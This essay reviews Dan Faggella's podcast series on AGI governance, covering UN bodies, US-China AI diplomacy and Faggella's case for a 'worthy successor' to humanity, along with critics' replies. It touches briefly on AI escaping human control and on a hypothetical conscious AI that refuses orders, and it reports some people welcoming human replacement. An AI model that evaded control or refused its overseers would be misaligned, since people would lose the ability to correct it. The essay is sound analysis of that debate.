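In The Trajectory's *A Multi-Pronged Approach to Pre-AGI Coordination*, Xue describes governance as an adaptive network in which the UN sets frameworks among nations while companies, safety institutes and industry associations do their own work. He would not wait for any one institution. Such a network has some resilience, because safety institutes can keep comparing test results when diplomats have stopped talking. But everyone involved could also assume that someone else will do the hardest job.

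Xue helped to develop China's idea of "agile governance", which he explained to Senator Sanders in an exchange published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. He argued that regulation is always slower than technology, so regulators should stop trying to be accurate and comprehensive, act quickly and fill the gaps later. He also said that governments and companies should deal with the risks together instead of trying to outwit each other. On Sinica's *Agile Governance*, Xue traced China's policy from its 2017 AI plan through the 2021 crackdown on technology companies to its rules on generative AI, and discussed whether the approach could work in liberal democracies.

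Part of the method's speed comes from China's political system. An American agency that issued a rule with known gaps could expect companies to challenge it in court, and Congress seldom amends a law within months. The method also fits some dangers better than others. A regulator can correct a weak rule on deepfakes after a year of problems, but might not get a second chance with an AI that had escaped control.

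Xue has also supported more formal institutions. He and Russell both served, in a personal capacity, on an expert panel on AGI formed at the request of the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* lists the members. The panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a session on AGI and, according to The Millennium Project's *AGI governance* (2025), to begin with a global observatory that would track research and give early warnings. An observatory could be useful both to someone who wants proof of safety before development proceeds and to someone who wants a flexible network. The panel also proposed a certification system, a framework convention and a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI.

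Beridze is more cautious about borrowing from old treaties. Before joining UNICRI, he worked for the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban. In The Trajectory's *Can the UN Help with Global AGI Governance?*, he points out that chemical weapons were narrow, outdated and ultimately unwanted, whereas AI is general, improves fast and appeals to everybody.

The contrast is a little too sharp, because the treaty also covers chemicals that industry wants. Thiodiglycol is used to make inks and dyes as well as mustard gas, so the treaty bans certain uses and requires plant inspections instead of banning the substance. A ban on certain uses of AI could work similarly, but a chemical plant needs visible changes before it can make weapons, while a data centre can switch from weather forecasting to hacking by loading another program.

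UN bodies can bring states together, collect evidence, train officials and write standards, but they can't force a powerful state to accept inspectors. General Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind members, and the United States and China can each veto Security Council action. Ibaraki's AI for Good initiative, linked in the notes to The Trajectory's *The Beginning of AGI Global Coordination*, belongs to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose technical standards are voluntary unless countries write them into law. In YPO's *AGI Might Be Already Here* (2026), Ibaraki describes AGI as a spectrum along which people are already moving, and he is optimistic about the result. On that view, a standards body can keep revising its work as AI advances, but a treaty that takes effect when AGI arrives would be hard to apply because nobody could agree on the date.

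In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is meant to build a shared understanding of the evidence, and the Dialogue regularly brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society, according to UNU-CPR, a research centre of the United Nations University. The panel's forty experts are to write a yearly summary that informs policy without prescribing it. The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and limited both bodies to non-military AI.

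The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called global coordination "limited and uneven" and proposed a roadmap to turn talk into commitments. Even a good roadmap would leave out military AI, which drives much of the rivalry. The panel could still help governments agree on what the dangers are, but it has no power to look for secret projects, which Faggella wanted his transparency body to do.

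The United States and China, the two strongest AI powers, also disagree in their policy statements about whether the UN should lead (*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2025). Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expected China to gain influence in international organisations as Washington dismissed global governance of AI, though those organisations might come to matter less. Either way, he thought, hard problems of oversight would need both countries to take part.

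### Can Washington and Beijing trust each other?

Brown's interview on The Trajectory is titled *AI Cooperation and Competition Between the US and China*. His own work is mostly about competition. In 2018, he and Pavneet Singh wrote a Pentagon study of how Chinese investors gained access to American technology through start-ups. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Why Venture Capital is Indispensable for U.S. Industrial Strategy*, the two discussed how private investment could help the United States compete. Anyone who wants to win that competition will look for ways to cooperate without giving it up.

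The obvious candidate is keeping dangerous abilities away from terrorists and criminals. A speaker on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), in an episode about a US-China dialogue in Geneva meant to feed ideas to the two governments, said that both countries worry about outsiders using AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks. A list by Joel Predd of the RAND Corporation, a guest in Faggella's companion series on US-China relations, helps to show how far shared interests go. Predd and his RAND colleague Jim Mitre named five national security problems from AGI:

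- a sudden decisive weapon
- a broad shift in national power
- amateurs able to make weapons of mass destruction
- AI that acts outside human control
- instability between states

Both governments lose from the last three, but each might hope to gain from the first two and would be reluctant to reveal how close it was to either.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, argue in The Trajectory's *What Makes US-China Alignment Around AGI So Hard* that trusting China on AGI is dangerous, and they point to continuing espionage. Spying makes one-sided restraint riskier, because an American company that slowed down could still have its work stolen by a rival that hadn't. It is a weaker argument against a verified agreement, because states usually negotiate inspections when they don't trust each other. Faggella opened the companion series by interviewing Jack Shanahan, a retired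 general who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, in The Trajectory's *Avoiding an AI Race While Keeping America Strong*. Any American negotiator would have to convince people at home that an agreement could do both.

Ord's favourite precedent is from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted fewer nuclear bombers and somebody eventually thought of sawing the planes in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord argues that good verification ideas take years of thought, which is a reason to start early. Governments could similarly destroy chips in front of witnesses, but not a training method or a set of weights, because nobody can prove that no copy remains.

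Diplomacy in 2026 has not reached that stage. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 24 September, the German Marshall Fund's *Prospects for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks* asked whether the two countries could find practical areas of cooperation while competing intensely. The newsletter Pekingnology described the talks planned for that month as the two countries' first on AI safety since Donald Trump returned to office. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reported that the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after the summit.

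Such a channel could be valuable in a crisis. If criminals in one country used AI to attack the other's power grid, officials could quickly explain that their government was not responsible. The channel would do less to address the race, because neither side would use it to report its own breakthroughs. But it doesn't require trust or inspectors, which is probably why it came first.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026),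 found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Two years earlier, in the month Faggella published his interview with Brown, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House had put that promise in writing.

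## What the interviews do for the case for a posthuman successor

Washington and Beijing both talk about keeping humans in control of AI, or at least of weapons. Faggella wants the two governments to cooperate for a further reason: whatever eventually takes control from humans should deserve to have it. His case has four steps:

1. Intelligence will pass beyond humans, in machines or in people so altered that they are no longer human.
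2. What it becomes matters more than anything else people can influence.
3. An uncontrolled race would select the most powerful successor, whether or not it was worth having.
4. People therefore have to coordinate before anyone builds a successor.

Faggella bases step 1 on his view that every species dies out or evolves into another. He bases step 2 on the scale of what could follow. On John Koetsier's podcast, he imagined simulating a trillion years of "post-human bliss" and gave Shakespeare writing his best sonnet as one sample of it. In his essay, he calls shaping future intelligence the highest creative act open to humanity, and says that if the universe has a purpose, AGI is far more likely than we are to discover it.

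He illustrates step 3 with an old story. As Alexander the Great lay dying, his companions supposedly asked him who should have his kingdom, and he replied, "To the strongest." Faggella agrees that kingdoms go to the strongest. He leaves open whether human solidarity could prove stronger than selfishness and tribalism.

Step 4 is only that people must coordinate first. Someone who never wants a successor could accept this and use the coordination to prevent one. To argue for building a successor, Faggella must make the separate judgement that a being of greater worth should take over from us. He must also assume that people would choose better by acting together than they would in a race.

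### Which steps the guests accept

The guests who would bar superintelligence share Faggella's fear of a race but reject his goal. Russell also accepts much of the forecast. In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), a talk to other AI safety researchers, he said that people have to plan for AI that exceeds human abilities. He mentioned those who think the planet would be better off with intelligent machines in place of humans, said he disagreed, and suggested taking a vote on it.

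Leahy's forecast is even closer to Faggella's. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025), he expects that a more intelligent species would win if it wanted our resources. But he is describing how humanity could go extinct if that species was neither wise nor kind. He wants governments to prevent this, and Miotti thinks they can. Miotti and Faggella have both been guests on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, and Faggella's episode discussed whether humanity should *eventually* create AGI.

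Yudkowsky hopes enhanced humans could one day build a safe AI, so he might accept step 1 in some form. He would require the AI to share human aims, whereas Faggella would let a successor's values outgrow ours.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and then spend a long period, the Long Reflection, working out what future to aim for. Faggella's procedure for steering reverses this order, starting with the distant goals.

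The remaining guests' arguments for coordination don't depend on the idea of a worthy successor. Standards for AI services, an observatory at the United Nations and a channel for reporting incidents are useful however long humans stay in charge. These guests' agreement with Faggella about governance therefore doesn't mean that they endorse succession.

The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances of this kind "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they were good for business. Faggella and Miotti could likewise support the same treaty for opposite reasons. They could do so for a long time, because a twenty-year ban is a short delay to someone who thinks about the future of the galaxy.

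The alliance would break up when regulators had to decide what could end the ban. Russell would ask for evidence that humans would remain in control of the new system, and Faggella would ask whether it was fit to take control from them. An obedient AI with no inner life could pass Russell's test and fail Faggella's, while a wise and conscious AI that refused to take orders might pass only Faggella's.

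### The symposia and Brad Carson

Faggella also raised the question of a posthuman successor with invited audiences in 2025. The first gathering, in June, was at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco, where guests discussed how humanity might hand over power to a superhuman intelligence. Tangermann writes in *Perchance to Dream*, drawing on a Wired report, that Faggella's reason for holding it was that people at the big AI labs know AGI is likely to end humanity but don't talk about it. Faggella wrote on LinkedIn that his guests included "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI" and founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion.

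Faggella's complaint about the labs is only partly fair. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. But they rarely discuss in public whether some kinds of replacement would be acceptable, which is the question he wanted to raise.

The second symposium took place in September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel, who attended as a journalist, describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, spoke there. Faggella also interviewed him for the companion series on US-China relations. Their exchange at the symposium is the clearest disagreement about succession between Faggella and one of his podcast guests, though it was not part of the governance series.

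Carson told the audience that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing" and insisted that people could still choose to have it as "just a tool for us". Faggella called him brave for entering what he said was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. In his own talk, Faggella said that trying to preserve the human species as it is would be silly, and that people could ask "the cosmic questions" instead of tying their moral hopes forever to 23 chromosomes. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether we should let AI carry the flame if AI could spread it much further.

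Carson's point counts against step 1, because people who can choose to keep AI as a tool don't have to plan for a successor. Faggella's talk was mostly about step 2. He could grant that tools are possible and still think a future with only tools and humans would waste most of what intelligence might become.

Carson has argued elsewhere that people can still restrain AI, as biologists restrained genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Biologists had paused some experiments in 1974, and at Asilomar they agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can control how a technology develops, but weaker evidence that they can give one up.

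Faggella's best answer to Carson would be that a country that built only tools would fear losing to one that built something more independent. But that fear is a reason for an agreement, which Carson also wants. The notes to The Trajectory's *Brad Carson* describe his concern with restraint and understanding between rivals, and his worry that fear could become a strategic liability.

The people who disagreed with Carson also disagreed with one another. Over drinks after the New York event, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution, and that only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher at a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because developers had trained AI on human writing and so the human spirit would live on. By that standard, an ordinary chatbot would already qualify as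 a successor. Faggella's standard is much higher, and the researcher's view is a problem for him because a company that shared it would have no reason to wait for a worthier successor.

### Would a race produce something worse?

Faggella concedes that ungoverned competition might produce a vastly more capable AI that is better able to survive and spread. This threatens step 3, because he defines a worthy successor by nearly the same qualities and treats moral value as following from them. If it does, competition that selects for those qualities also selects for moral value.

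Some people draw that conclusion, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement in 2022. Vox reports that Verdon describes the movement as "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and thinks people should help by developing AI as fast as possible. He accepts something like Faggella's first two steps but sees no need for the fourth.

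Faggella could reply that a race may end in a war that leaves no successor. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this is 60% with a race and 10% with coordination. The race would then have the higher expected value only if its successor was worth more than 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25 times as much as one produced by coordination. Someone who expects the winner of the race to be vastly more capable, and who thinks worth grows with capability, could still prefer the race.

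The reply is stronger if coordination only delays the more capable AI. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the podcast lists among its guests, calculated that for someone who wants the most value in the long run, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a late start loses only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. By that reasoning, even a committed successionist should prefer a few centuries of careful development to a race, unless competition is the only way to make an AI that can look after itself. Robin Hanson, an economist whom Faggella interviewed for his "Worthy Successor" series, holds that a successor must be adaptive, and competition is a natural way to test for that.

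The best reply is probably to separate worth from power. An AI could conquer the galaxy and feel nothing, and by Faggella's own account the flame would then have gone out. Companies in a race have no reason to check whether their AI feels anything. If consciousness is a separate condition, step 3 still holds, though Faggella would have to add consciousness to his short definition. The governing body would then need a test for consciousness in machines, and scientists have not agreed on one.

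Faggella makes another awkward, though smaller, admission in the essay when he writes that nobody can tell which paths would lead to more or less suffering. If so, a committee would be guessing, just as competitors in a race would. He could answer that people who don't know the outcome should avoid irreversible steps, such as creating a successor that no human could switch off. This is a good argument for waiting, but it gives the committee little help in choosing a path once the waiting is over.

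### Shared goals without a shared morality

Faggella says it is "literally impossible" to get everyone to agree on a single moral good. He still wants humanity to set shared "North Star" goals for the future of intelligence, which sounds like the same task.

People can agree on a goal without agreeing on the reasons for it. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that in the UNESCO discussions before the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, people with violently opposed ideologies agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. Faggella could similarly hope that Christians, Confucians and utilitarians would all support one list of futures for their own reasons.

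Such a list would probably consist mainly of things to avoid. Hardly anyone wants an engineered plague or an AI that tortures people, and when Wright interviewed Faggella, they spent part of the conversation on succession scenarios to avoid. People are far less likely to agree on the future Faggella wants. In his essay he asks for the support of the global population as well as its leaders, yet he joked in New York that almost any other audience in the country would side with Carson. Russell would vote against Faggella. If the procedure worked as the essay describes, the most likely result would be an instruction to the governing body to keep humans in charge.

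Faggella can reply that opinions will change once people have lived with capable AI and started to alter their own minds, and that a vote today should not bind people centuries from now. That is reasonable, but it also means that nobody should build a successor until opinion has changed, which could take longer than he would like. He also cannot use an objective morality to override voters, because he writes that there is no universal "right" for values. He can call a successor worthy by his own standards and try to persuade others.

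### The humanist objection

In her essay for Vox, Samuel objects to the idea of cosmic value, arguing that nothing is valuable from the point of view of the universe. Value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us", so a species that is more valuable in the abstract has no claim to take our place.

A successionist can accept that nothing is valuable unless it is valuable to someone, and answer that a conscious AI would be someone too, so its trillion years of bliss would be valuable to it. According to the notes to The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, the astronomer holds a version of this view. He thinks wasting the chance of a far more diverse and potent future would be a greater tragedy than losing our species.

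Humanists and successionists differ here over whether anyone is worse off if happy beings never come to exist, an old question in population ethics. The philosopher Jan Narveson thought not, and said that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. If he was right, the humans who would lose their place have a complaint that AIs nobody builds do not. But the same principle gives us little reason to mind if people stopped having children and humanity died out quietly, which most humanists would mind very much. To answer Rees, a humanist has to explain why future humans count and possible AIs don't.

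Samuel points out that farming changed the shape of our jaws and that algorithms are changing our attention, and she thinks a humanism built on fixed human traits is a poor guide. She wants a new humanism that helps us decide which changes to accept. That concedes part of step 1, and Faggella could ask which "us" decides what is valuable to us when we are always changing. Samuel could answer that the people alive at each stage should decide, which would let humanity change a great deal without being replaced against its will.

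A different objection is that something can be well worth making without being a reason to get rid of what already exists. In a LessWrong discussion, *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, one writer imagines an engineered forest with easy handholds on the trees, peaches and walnuts, fireflies, no biting insects, and bears and wolves that never attack people. The writer thinks this forest would be wonderful but would still not want it to replace all forests.

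The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a general form of this view in his essay "Rescuing Conservatism". He thought that we have reason to keep a valuable thing because it is that particular thing, even when we could exchange it for something rather better. On that view, Faggella could show that a successor would be worth more than humanity without showing that it should replace us.

Successionists can reply that Cohen did not think the reason to preserve existing things outweighed every possible gain, and that Faggella imagines an enormous gain. They can also deny that they are trying to maximise anything. Parents who make way for their children don't first calculate that the children are worth more, and humanity might choose a successor in the same spirit. The second reply is more attractive, but it requires consent, so it would not justify a company building a successor while most people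 objected.

Other critics focus on why people hold the view. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people who build AI feel a painful conflict between their work and its dangers, and that ideas spread when they ease that conflict by casting the builder as a hero on the right side of history. This may well explain some of the enthusiasm in San Francisco, but it cannot show that the view is false. It also fits Faggella less well than it fits lab employees, because he runs a research firm and wants strict controls on the labs.

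Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label misleads because many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism but still want posthumans to displace our species, so long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Faggella's essay treats enhanced humans and AI as two routes to the same transition, so his view includes both kinds of successor. He could reply that a person who chooses to change loses much less than one displaced by a machine, but that doesn't help people who would rather stay as they are.

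### What the governance series adds

Faggella has always been open about the purpose of his podcast. Its standard description says that he asks leaders "what's after man" and how to create a worthy successor, and it appears even in the notes to the interview with Miotti, which is titled "A Human-First AI Future". He does not say that he started the governance series to win policy people over to succession, and his choice of guests suggests that he didn't, since someone looking for converts would be unlikely to invite Yudkowsky, Leahy, Miotti and Russell.

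The series probably still helps Faggella. An official who would turn down a panel on replacing humanity can accept an interview about governance, so the series brings the posthuman question to people who seldom encounter it in their work. Faggella also gets a public record of each guest's position, which he can use in later arguments. For example, the notes to a later episode of The Trajectory link back to Russell's interview.

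The governance guests also give him practical proposals, which the "Worthy Successor" series largely lacks. That series had reached its thirtieth episode with The Trajectory's *Benjamin Bratton*, and its guests disagree widely about what a successor should be. In the episode list, Faggella summarises Joe Carlsmith's view as that a wiser civilisation using AI would itself be the successor, while Stephen Wolfram's episode is about whether there is such a thing as a worthy successor. Regulators can't act on that debate yet, but governments could start now on red lines, inspections and observatories, which might preserve time for it.

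There is little evidence that the interviews have been influential. Samuel calls successionism highly influential and reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape federal AI policy came to the New York symposium. Their presence shows that Faggella can attract such people, but Carson also came, and he came to disagree. The rich backers she names, such as the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, have mostly associated themselves with e/acc, whose supporters want AI to develop faster and with less control than Faggella does. Nobody seems to have traced a law, an official policy or a guest's change of mind to the governance interviews.
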